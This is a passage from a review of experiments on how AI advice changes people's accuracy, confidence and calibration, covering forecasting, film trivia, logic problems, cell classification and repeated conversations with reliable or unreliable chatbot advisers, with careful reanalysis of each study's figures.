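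Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is reasonable. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that first corrects the model's confidence, then picks suitable hedging phrases from a collection and rewrites the answer with them. An ensemble of language models rated how confident the rewritten answers sounded, so it is unclear whether people would interpret the hedges the same way.

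### Forecasting real events with an assistant

A model can't have memorised the answers to questions about the future, as it may have for trivia, and events eventually show who was right. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people made six numerical forecasts in November 2023 about the end of the year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. They had to consult a chatbot at least once, with a limit of 25 messages.

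The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models. The researchers instructed one to follow the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They instructed the other to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things had happened before. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

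People with the superforecasting assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and people with the biased assistant had one 28% lower. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. This is surprising, because when the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the biased one was further off on all six questions. On the migrant question, its forecast was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant.

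Much of the puzzle comes from a question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many people seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price and given numbers that were far too low. The biased assistant's users did better because their numbers were higher. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

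Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model may help people think. A simpler possibility is that when a quantity is unfamiliar, even a poor estimate can bring people's guesses into roughly the right range. The control group does not show whether people would have done better or worse with no chatbot. The main forecasts were also single numbers, without probabilities or ranges, so the study shows that people's estimates got closer to the truth but not whether their confidence was justified.

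*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) provides some evidence that consulting an AI can make people overconfident. Nearly 300 managers and executives saw recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and predicted what the price would be in a month. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, and the other half discussed the share with their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

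This result gives some reason for concern about overconfidence, but the evidence is limited. All the forecasts were about the same company's share price, so a single price movement could have made the optimistic group look right or wrong. The comparison group talked to colleagues, which may itself reduce overconfidence.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, used 30 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Participants worked in teams of three, some with a language model, but each person gave their own probabilities. This allows Brier scores, which the other two experiments could not give for their main forecasts:

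| Forecaster | Number of people | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The AI models alone | – | 0.055 |
| The market | – | 0.035 |

Overall, the people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than the people without it and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the AI to check their guesses scored worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% every time. This could happen if people ask the AI to support what they already think and then become more certain of it.

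But Ming grouped people afterwards by how they had worked, and two of the groups had only nine members. The people who reasoned with the AI also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so the pilot can't show that their way of using it caused their success. Ming also excluded one person for a Brier score below zero, which is impossible for an average of squared numbers and suggests an error in recording or calculation. Participants came for three sessions, but Ming reports only overall averages, so we can't tell whether anyone's forecasts got better or worse with practice.

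## Questions the AI gets wrong and tasks it helps with

Two studies from 2026 gave people AI help with hard questions and reached opposite results. In one, people with AI got fewer answers right and became far more confident. In the other, they got more answers right and were better calibrated. Much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. One team chose questions that its AI model got wrong, while the other chose a subject in which AI models did much better than the participants.

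### Film questions with wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. Participants all got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong. After the first experiment, they used stored answers from the model so that technical failures could not affect the results.

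In the last three experiments, the researchers also paid about half of the participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | How people got the advice | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI / with AI | Right answers without AI / with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | On request, live | No | 36% / 6% | – |
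| 1b | On request, stored | No | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | On request, stored | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | On request, stored | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | On request, stored | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3 | On request, stored | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 | Shown automatically | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4 | Shown automatically | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

The best-known figures from this study come from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* lists them together, as if they came from a single comparison. The fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% comes from experiment 1b alone. The fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% is an average across experiments 2 to 4 for people with no money at stake. Among those people, "I don't know" answers fell from about 28% to about 1%.

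Only experiment 2 measured confidence, and it used a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it, about two and a half times as high. When money was at stake, it was 38 without AI and 74 with it, so the claim that confidence "nearly doubled" fits only the people playing for money.

The accuracy figures are shares of all six questions, so an "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer. If we count only the questions people answered, accuracy in experiment 3 was 41% without AI and 11% with it (again with no money at stake). The headline figures therefore understate how much less reliable people's answers were with AI than without it.

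We can also roughly estimate overconfidence from Experiment 2 by treating the confidence scale as a probability. Without AI or money at stake, people were 30% confident and 28% right, so they were overconfident by 2 percentage points. With AI, they were 76% confident and 10% right, so they were overconfident by 66 points. These are group averages, and people rated their confidence even when they had declined to answer, so the 2-point gap doesn't show that individuals were well calibrated. But the difference between the groups is too large for these problems to explain.

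### Why people stopped saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation, which also fits the confidence ratings, is that the threshold could have stayed the same while people's confidence rose above it. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI and money at stake were 74% confident on average, so answering made sense given what they believed, and their mistake was believing the advice.

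The averages for experiment 3 imply that, over six questions, the payment rule would cost a typical person about 36 cents with AI and about 3 cents without it. The basic payment for taking part was only £0.30.

Money made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, it raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI from 2% to 8%, and their accuracy from 11% to 16%. They also asked for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Asking less often can't fully explain the gain in accuracy, because money also doubled accuracy in experiment 4, where the advice appeared automatically. People there probably rejected more of it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments.

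Whether people asked for the advice or saw it automatically made little difference. With no money at stake, "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared either way. Accuracy was a little lower when the advice appeared automatically (7%, versus 11% on request), but these figures come from separate experiments, without random assignment between them. People who could choose also asked for advice on nearly every question, which left little room for a difference.

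Trusting a chatbot on film trivia isn't unreasonable, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked the questions to make the model fail. The researchers also tried three newer models, which all failed the hardest question, about the car a character drives, but often got the others right. The experiments therefore can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, or whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the advice were usually right.

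People were bad at noticing wrong advice, even on questions they could have answered themselves. Their accuracy fell by about two-thirds, which would not have happened if the advice had only filled gaps in their knowledge. Many people must have given up right answers that they already had or would have reached on their own.

### Novices with hours to work

Zhang and colleagues tested a very different situation, a trial in which novices did computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's performance under both conditions. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience but little experience of biology experiments. They worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task.

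People in the comparison condition could search the internet but could not use AI, including the AI summaries in search results. Those with AI could use several leading models from 2025 and compare their answers. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Both groups were overconfident, but AI users were better calibrated and were right more often at every level of stated confidence above 40%. A calibration curve shows how accurate people are at each level of confidence, but not how often they use each level. AI users reported more confidence than the others at every stage of the work, so more of their answers may have been at the top of the scale, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was large.

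A better calibration curve doesn't guarantee lower overconfidence overall. Suppose, using invented shares, that people without AI report 100% confidence in a fifth of their answers and 20% in the rest, while people with AI report 100% in three-fifths and 20% in the rest. Suppose also that, as in the trial, the 100% answers are right 35% of the time without AI and 45% with it, and that both groups' 20% answers are right 10% of the time. Overconfidence is then 0.21 without AI and 0.37 with it, even though the AI users' curve is closer to the diagonal.

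The better curve also doesn't show that people became better judges of their own knowledge, because AI made the tasks easier, and easier tasks tend to reduce overconfidence by themselves. The AI users' habits may also have helped. About 83% of them tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, whereas people in the film experiments had only one short answer to rely on. Zhang and colleagues did not vary how people checked answers, so the trial can't show how much checking contributed.

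### Estimating your own score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge their own performance when they work with AI. Their preprint, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, was later retitled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. Participants worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They rated their confidence after every answer and estimated their total score at the end.

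In the first study, 246 people with AI scored 13.0 out of 20 on average but thought they had scored 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people had averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI. The second study recruited its own comparison group and promised participants extra pay for estimating their scores accurately:

| Second study | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 245 | 207 |
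| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence when right (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence when wrong (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people with AI, because AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. This doesn't support the title of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. AI also made no real difference to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

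The confidence ratings for individual answers even suggest that the AI users were less overconfident. Treated as probabilities, the ratings imply overconfidence of about 0.18 with AI and 0.27 without it. This comparison is tentative because participants rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain" rather than giving a probability. The researchers also excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited for the group without AI but only five from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly, which may have made the groups less comparable.

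Much of the AI users' error seems to have come from overestimating the AI. After the task, participants in the first study thought ChatGPT would have solved nearly 18 of the 20 problems by itself. When the researchers tested it alone, it averaged 13.65, slightly more than the participants scored with its help. About 59% of participants described relying heavily on it, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who works this way and thinks the model gets 18 right will expect to score about the same.

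In both studies, participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlations were weak, and participants may also have overrated their understanding of AI.

People who use AI don't always overestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Those who had practised with AI underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions on average, compared with 0.93 for those who had practised without it. The experiment's groups did not differ significantly in prediction error or in how well their confidence tracked their right answers.

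### How often the AI has to be right

The film experiments show what happens when nearly all the advice is wrong. To work out what would happen with a mixture of right and wrong advice, we need three numbers: people's accuracy without AI (*U*), with wrong advice (*W*) and with right advice (*R*). If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, people's accuracy with it is

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*

This is higher than their accuracy without AI when

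*p* > (*U* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

In the film experiments, *U* was about 27% and *W* about 9%. The researchers didn't measure *R* because they chose questions on which the advice would be wrong. If we assume that people would answer 90% of the questions correctly when given correct advice, the break-even point is (27 − 9) / (90 − 9), or about 22%. An AI that was right more often than that would make people more accurate on these questions overall, despite the harm from its wrong advice.

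The result doesn't depend heavily on *R* being 90%. If people given right advice answered only 70% of questions correctly, the break-even point would be about 30%. The 9% figure for people given wrong advice may be slightly too high, because at least one of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle in the film *Momo*, was right according to the study's answer key. If people given wrong advice got nothing right, the break-even point would again be 30%, with *R* at 90%. The break-even point stays low mainly because people do badly on these questions by themselves.

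An experiment can measure all three numbers by varying the accuracy of the advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with 1,372 people across three experiments. Participants solved reasoning problems, many of them with an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of about 46% without AI, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. The break-even point is therefore (46 − 31) / (71 − 31), or about 38%. It is higher than in the film experiments because people were better at these problems without help.

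Participants were also poor at telling when the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, those who consulted it followed right advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Using it made them more confident even when it led them to a wrong answer. In the third experiment, the researchers paid participants for right answers and gave them feedback after each answer, but this did not eliminate the harm from wrong advice.

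The same calculation shows why AI was so likely to help the biology novices, who got only about 5% right without it. Even if wrong advice had left them with no right answers and right advice had brought them to 90%, the AI would have needed to be right only about 6% of the time to help.

### Why calibration needs its own break-even point

AI reduces overconfidence only if it raises accuracy by more than it raises confidence. In the second film experiment, confidence without money at stake rose by 46 percentage points. Accuracy would have had to rise by the same amount, from 28% to 74%, to keep overconfidence at the level it was without AI.

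The next table shows how often the AI would have to be right for that to happen. It is based on the results of that experiment, the earlier assumption that people would answer 90% of questions correctly when the advice was right, and the further assumption that they would be 76% confident whether the advice was right or wrong.

| Share of AI advice that is right | People's accuracy | People's confidence | Overconfidence |
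| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 28% | 30% | 0.02 |
| 0% | 10% | 76% | 0.66 |
| 22% | 28% | 76% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 0.26 |
| 80% | 74% | 76% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 90% | 76% | −0.14 |

When the AI is right 22% of the time, using it leaves people's accuracy unchanged. Their overconfidence doesn't return to its original level until the AI is right about 80% of the time, so between those two rates, AI makes people more accurate but worse calibrated. If the AI is right much more than 80% of the time, people become underconfident.

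The assumption about confidence is a simplification, since people sometimes recognise a right answer and feel surer of it. But the difference may be small. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, AI users were only about three points more confident when right than when wrong.

The 80% figure is specific to the film questions, on which people without AI were barely overconfident. On the law school problems, people without AI were overconfident, so AI could be less accurate without making overconfidence worse. ChatGPT was right only 68% of the time on those problems, yet overconfidence stayed about the same or fell, depending on the measure.

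These calculations also assume that the AI's past reliability doesn't affect how people respond to its advice. Over several conversations, people might learn to trust a reliable AI more than an unreliable one, which would change both break-even points.

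## Confidence that shifts and stays shifted after the AI has gone

Working with an AI that states its confidence might change how sure people are of answers they give by themselves. When two people make decisions together, their average confidence levels tend to converge, and they can stay closer after each person goes back to working alone. Psychologists call this confidence alignment. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also happens with an AI, and whether it lasts once the AI has gone.

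### Alone, together and alone again

The 270 participants guessed whether people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and used a slider to show their guess and how sure they were, from 51% to 100%. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone.

The AI was a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. For each person in the dataset, it gave a prediction and a confidence percentage. The researchers picked the second-stage questions so that the AI was right on 32 of the 40 (80%), almost exactly matching its average confidence of 80.4%. Without its help, the participants were right about 64% of the time.

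The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the second stage:

- With the AI as an adviser, people saw its prediction and then gave a final answer.
- With the AI as a peer, the final answer was whichever one had the higher stated confidence.
- With the AI as the decision-maker, its answer always counted and people only watched.

Half of the people in each version got feedback after every question in all three stages, and the other half got none.

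In every version of the study, people gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's prediction for that question. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), the university's summary of the study, reverses this order. Because people answered first, they can't have felt surer because the AI had just agreed with them. If the AI affected their confidence in a new answer, it did so through what they had seen on earlier questions.

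### How far confidence moved

Li and colleagues averaged each person's confidence over a stage and took its distance from the AI's average:

alignment gap = |person's average confidence − 80.4%|

A smaller gap means closer alignment. Someone who goes from 70% to 76% confidence reduces their gap from 10.4 points to 4.4, and someone who goes from 90% to 85% reduces theirs from 9.6 to 4.6. The measure can miss large changes, though. A person who goes from 75% to 86% becomes much more confident, but their gap barely changes (from 5.4 points to 5.6).

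The next table shows how much the gap has fallen since the first stage, measured in Cohen's *d*. This is the change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The last column is the third-stage figure divided by the second-stage figure.

| | With the AI | Alone again | Share of the shift that remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.30 | 71% |
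| No feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 | 78% |
| Feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) | 58% |

These effects are small to moderate, and most of the shift remained when people went back to working alone. But they did so only later in the same session, which the researchers expected to take half an hour in total.

Feedback reduced the shift, probably because people could see how often they were wrong. It seems to have worked by limiting how far they moved initially. Once the AI had gone, the gap widened again by about the same amount in both groups (0.12 without feedback and 0.13 with it).

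The AI's role made no significant difference. Even people who only watched it make decisions moved towards its level of confidence, which suggests that seeing the percentages was enough to cause the shift.

When people had the AI as an adviser, their confidence in their final answers was on average 3.0 points from the AI's confidence, compared with 7.9 points for the answers they gave before seeing its prediction. Matching the AI's confidence is reasonable for final answers that copy the AI, which are right about 80% of the time, but it is a mistake for answers people give by themselves, which are right 64% of the time. An average participant who fully matched the AI's confidence on their own answers would be overconfident by about 0.17, even though the AI was well calibrated.

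### Why the same shift helps some people and harms others

Participants' accuracy did not change significantly between stages, so any change in their confidence also changed their overconfidence. Whether that was an improvement depends on how accurate they were. In these invented examples, the AI's average confidence is 80% and everyone moves towards it:

| Share right | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Calibration |
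| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 65% | 72% | 0.05 | 0.12 | Worse |
| 75% | 60% | 70% | −0.15 | −0.05 | Better |
| 60% | 90% | 85% | 0.30 | 0.25 | Better |
| 70% | 65% | 78% | −0.05 | 0.08 | Worse |

The person in the last row starts out underconfident, so a small rise in confidence would have helped, but theirs rises too much. A rise in confidence reduces a person's miscalibration only if their accuracy is above the midpoint between their old and new confidence. For someone who moves from 65% to 72%, that midpoint is 68.5%, which is higher than the average participant's accuracy.

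Li and colleagues grouped participants by whether they were overconfident and whether they were more or less confident than the AI. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 (74%) were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving further towards the AI's confidence level would worsen their calibration. Another 25 (9%) were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its level would help. The remaining 44 (16%) were underconfident and less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level would help up to a point. The shares were similar in the third stage, at 72%, 11% and 17%.

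These percentages are often the closest available estimate of how many people the AI harmed, but they describe people's calibration at one point in time and don't count how many people's calibration got worse. The researchers also grouped people by their confidence after the AI could already have changed it. Someone who is right 64% of the time and drops from 85% to 79% confidence has become better calibrated, but would still be counted in the 74%.

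The study also reports strong correlations between alignment and calibration error within these groups, up to 0.985 among people who were overconfident and more confident than the AI. This is mostly arithmetic, because if two people in that group are equally accurate, the one whose confidence is closer to the AI's is also less overconfident.

Confidence may have become less informative about who was good at the task. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 in the second stage and 0.03 in the third, neither of which differs significantly from zero. But 0.17 was already weak, and a correlation can be significant in one stage and not in the next without having changed. The correlation also compares people with one another, so it doesn't show whether each person got worse at telling their own right answers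 from their wrong ones.

Poor calibration could also affect how people use advice. Among people who had the AI as an adviser, those with higher calibration error rejected right advice more often and accepted wrong advice less often, and their final answers were less accurate. Li and colleagues' explanation is that people who are too sure of their own answers stick to them. If so, an AI that makes people more confident could make them less willing to follow it, whereas the usual worry is that people will rely on AI too much. The correlations are modest (0.34 for rejecting right advice), and part of the link with final accuracy may reflect ability, because among overconfident people, those who get more answers wrong also have higher calibration error.

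### Whether the AI caused the shift

The experiment had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI. Most participants started less confident than the AI, so anything that made people more confident over time, such as getting used to the task, would also have reduced the gap between their confidence and the AI's.

Li and colleagues reply that confidence moved in both directions, since some people who started above the AI's confidence came down. But some of them would probably have come down anyway. A person's average confidence over 40 answers depends partly on chance, and people whose average is unusually high once tend to be closer to the group's average the next time. This effect, combined with a general rise in confidence with practice, could produce the same pattern. It could also explain why the shift was smaller with feedback, since people who see their mistakes have less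 reason to grow more confident.

Everyone also got the same questions in each stage. If the later sets felt easier, people would have been more confident on them even though they were no more accurate.

The incentives also make it unclear whether participants felt more confident or only reported higher numbers. They earned a bonus for any stage in which they got more than 90% right, but nothing for reporting their confidence honestly. After seeing 40 percentages that averaged about 80, some may have taken that as a normal number to report. In the version where the more confident answer won, participants also had a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

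*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and self-assessment, cites the study as showing that people who had worked with a high-confidence AI kept their raised confidence afterwards. The study can't quite support that, because all the participants worked with the same AI. To show that the AI's confidence made the difference, the study would have needed to compare it with a less confident AI.

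### The same AI with different levels of confidence

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback, then 100 with an AI prediction shown after each judgment. Finally, they judged 120 new images without feedback or AI predictions, and the researchers compared these answers with those from the first phase.

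Everyone saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers randomly varied how it expressed them:

- One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system.
- Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy. For over 80% of the images, these were at most 10% or at least 90%.
- The third saw only the label, "blast" or "non-blast".

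People in all three groups began far too confident. Almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, but only about 70% of their answers were on the right side of 50%. Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated by the final test. The reliability term of its Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' scores hardly changed. The group's average calibration curve implies that when its members said 90%, the cell was a blast about 68% of the time before they saw the AI and about 77% afterwards.

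This is stronger evidence than the income study provides. The three groups differed only in how the AI expressed its predictions, so practice, easier images or the loss of feedback can't explain why one group improved more than the others. Participants' chance of a $4 bonus also depended on their Brier score in the final test, so they had a reason to report what they believed.

The result supports only part of the earlier finding. It shows that a cautious AI can make people less sure of themselves, but the very confident display did not make people clearly more confident, perhaps because they were already near the top of the scale. Most people in the income study had room to move up. The evidence that an AI can raise people's confidence in their own later answers therefore still comes mainly from a study without a comparison group.

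People also seem to have learned less than the improvement suggests. Those who saw the cautious probabilities did not gain more in accuracy or discrimination than the other groups. They became less confident in general, but did not learn which cells they should be less sure about. An exploratory analysis that statistically corrected everyone's calibration before comparing their judgments supported the same conclusion. This general shift could easily become a disadvantage on another task where the person is more accurate and has good reason to be confident.

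The experiment also creates a dilemma for designers, because people learned best from a display that understated the AI's certainty. A doctor deciding whether to follow the classifier needs to know that it is nearly always right, but a student who copies its certainty will be overconfident. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the accurate probabilities available and telling people when a display has been toned down for teaching.

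Li and colleagues suggest feedback as a remedy, along with matching the AI's expressed confidence to the user. But feedback may limit an AI's influence without making people well calibrated. The novices were still badly overconfident while getting feedback on every one of their first 100 images, and Baranski and Petrusic had also found that feedback did not improve calibration.

### What happens with written advice

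Both experiments used classifiers that displayed a label or a number. Li and colleagues note that chatbots can express doubt in words, which may affect people differently.

The closest test with AI-generated text is the second study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, which followed the same alone-together-alone pattern. Its 300 participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Everyone planned the first and last events alone. About half saw advice from GPT-4 on the two in between, and the rest never saw any advice.

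The rise in confidence among people who saw the advice did not carry over to the last event. Before planning it, people who had seen advice and people who had not were both slightly less confident than they had been before the first event, by about the same amount.

This doesn't refute the income study, because the advice stated no level of confidence for people to match. People also saw advice only twice, compared with 40 times in the income study, and rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, which may hide small changes. Everyone read the same text and could not reply. A better test would have groups of people talk to chatbots that are equally accurate but express different levels of certainty, then answer new questions alone. If the chatbots' certainty carries over, the groups should differ in how sure they are of their answers, even when they are equally likely to be right.

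## Five conversations with a reliable or an unreliable adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn how far to rely on an AI over repeated conversations. By the last conversation, the AI's earlier accuracy affected how much people relied on it only if they had found out the right answer after each conversation.

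### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each had two possible answers, and people rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool (it goes down). The questions were meant to be hard, and the students in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

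Each person then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The person and the adviser exchanged short messages about each question for up to five minutes, and then the person answered it again. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but didn't mention that they had told it which answer to argue for or that it was allowed to lie.

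The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the first two experiments, the researchers randomly gave each person one of three advisers:

- The reliable adviser argued for the right answer all four times.
- The mixed adviser argued for it twice.
- The unreliable adviser never argued for it.

For these conversations, the researchers picked the two right answers and the two wrong answers that the person had been most confident about. The reliable adviser backed the right answers and corrected the wrong ones, and the unreliable adviser did the reverse. Every adviser agreed with the person twice and disagreed twice, so people couldn't judge an adviser by how often it agreed with them.

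The fifth conversation tested the effect of the adviser's record. In it, the adviser always argued against the person's first answer. In the first two experiments, the question was one the person had been very unsure about. Their first answer was right about half the time, so the adviser was also right about half the time, whatever its record.

Jones and colleagues used two measures. The first, persuasion, is whether the person ended up choosing the adviser's answer. Some people would change an uncertain answer anyway, so the researchers compared the result with a chance baseline of

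(1 − *c*)/2

where *c* is the person's confidence in their first answer, written as a fraction. A person who is certain would never switch by chance, and a person with no confidence at all would switch half the time. In the first experiment, the baseline averaged 40%.

The second measure, change in confidence, is half the difference between a person's starting and final positions on a scale from −100 (certain of the other answer) to +100 (certain of the adviser's answer). Someone who starts 20% confident in their own answer and ends up 76% confident in the adviser's goes from −20 to +76, which counts as 48 points.

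### What a track record changed

The table shows how many people chose the adviser's answer after the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Reliable adviser | Mixed adviser | Unreliable adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Person very unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Person very unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Person confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
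| 3 | Person confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Person confident, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Person confident, right half the time | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people relied on the unreliable adviser less, but in the first experiment it still persuaded 61% of them after four wrong answers in a row. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. The first two experiments used separate groups of students at different times, so other differences between the groups could explain this contrast. The third experiment removed that doubt by assigning feedback at random, and the pattern was the same. The gap between 38% and 48% was not significant.

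The third experiment also made persuasion much harder, because the final question was the one that the person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer. The 67% is the share of people who gave up a right answer they had been almost sure of, because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. Trusting that adviser was reasonable given what they had seen, but it made them easier to mislead.

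People who got feedback trusted the reliable adviser more and the unreliable one less, but they did not become more sceptical overall. Averaged across the two advisers, persuasion was 44% with feedback and 43% without it.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained, but two of their experiments suggest that it can also be gained. In the fourth experiment, the AI won over 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation. After four right answers it won over 90%, which was not a significant rise. But about 80% of the claims in the first conversations were true, compared with half of those in the last, and true claims may be easier to defend. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added afterwards, shows a statistically significant rise from 74% to 90%, though it was only marginally significant in another version of the analysis.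 In the third experiment, the reliable adviser did much better with feedback than without it, which also suggests that people can gain trust.

People's opinions of the adviser often didn't match how they used it. In the first experiment, people rated their likelihood of following the unreliable adviser in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, though most of them had just followed its advice. In the second, people who got no feedback said the reliable adviser had been wrong less often than the unreliable one, yet they relied on both equally. People also couldn't tell mistakes from deception. Those who had seen the unreliable adviser fail four times thought it was about as likely to have made errors as to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers.

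### One-line hints and human advisers

Half of the people in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line giving the AI's answer, without reasons. These hints persuaded 17% of people on the final question, while conversations persuaded 42%.

The track record had a similar effect, though. With feedback, reliable hints persuaded 25% of people and unreliable ones 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem to have mostly learned whether the AI's answer was a good clue, which doesn't require rapport with it. Conversation also made the AI more persuasive, whether its record was good or bad.

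In the fourth experiment, some people talked to GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, and others to another participant whom the researchers had told to argue for a given answer. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start. A perfect record made the AI a good deal more persuasive in the final conversation but made no significant difference for the human advisers.

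The experiment doesn't show that people trust machines more than other people. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it, but about half of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. Those who made this mistake were about as easy to persuade as the rest.

The two kinds of adviser also differed in what they knew. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had just tried the same hard questions. Even when they had the right answer to defend, they made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One told a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and much more likely to include calculations. A human adviser who knew more, such as a physics teacher, might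 have done as well as the AI and gained as much from a good record.

### Whether true claims persuade better

If false claims were much harder to defend, people could protect themselves by listening critically, even without feedback, but the evidence that they are harder to defend is limited. In the first experiment, true claims had no advantage in the final conversation. In the fourth, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing against it. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of significance.

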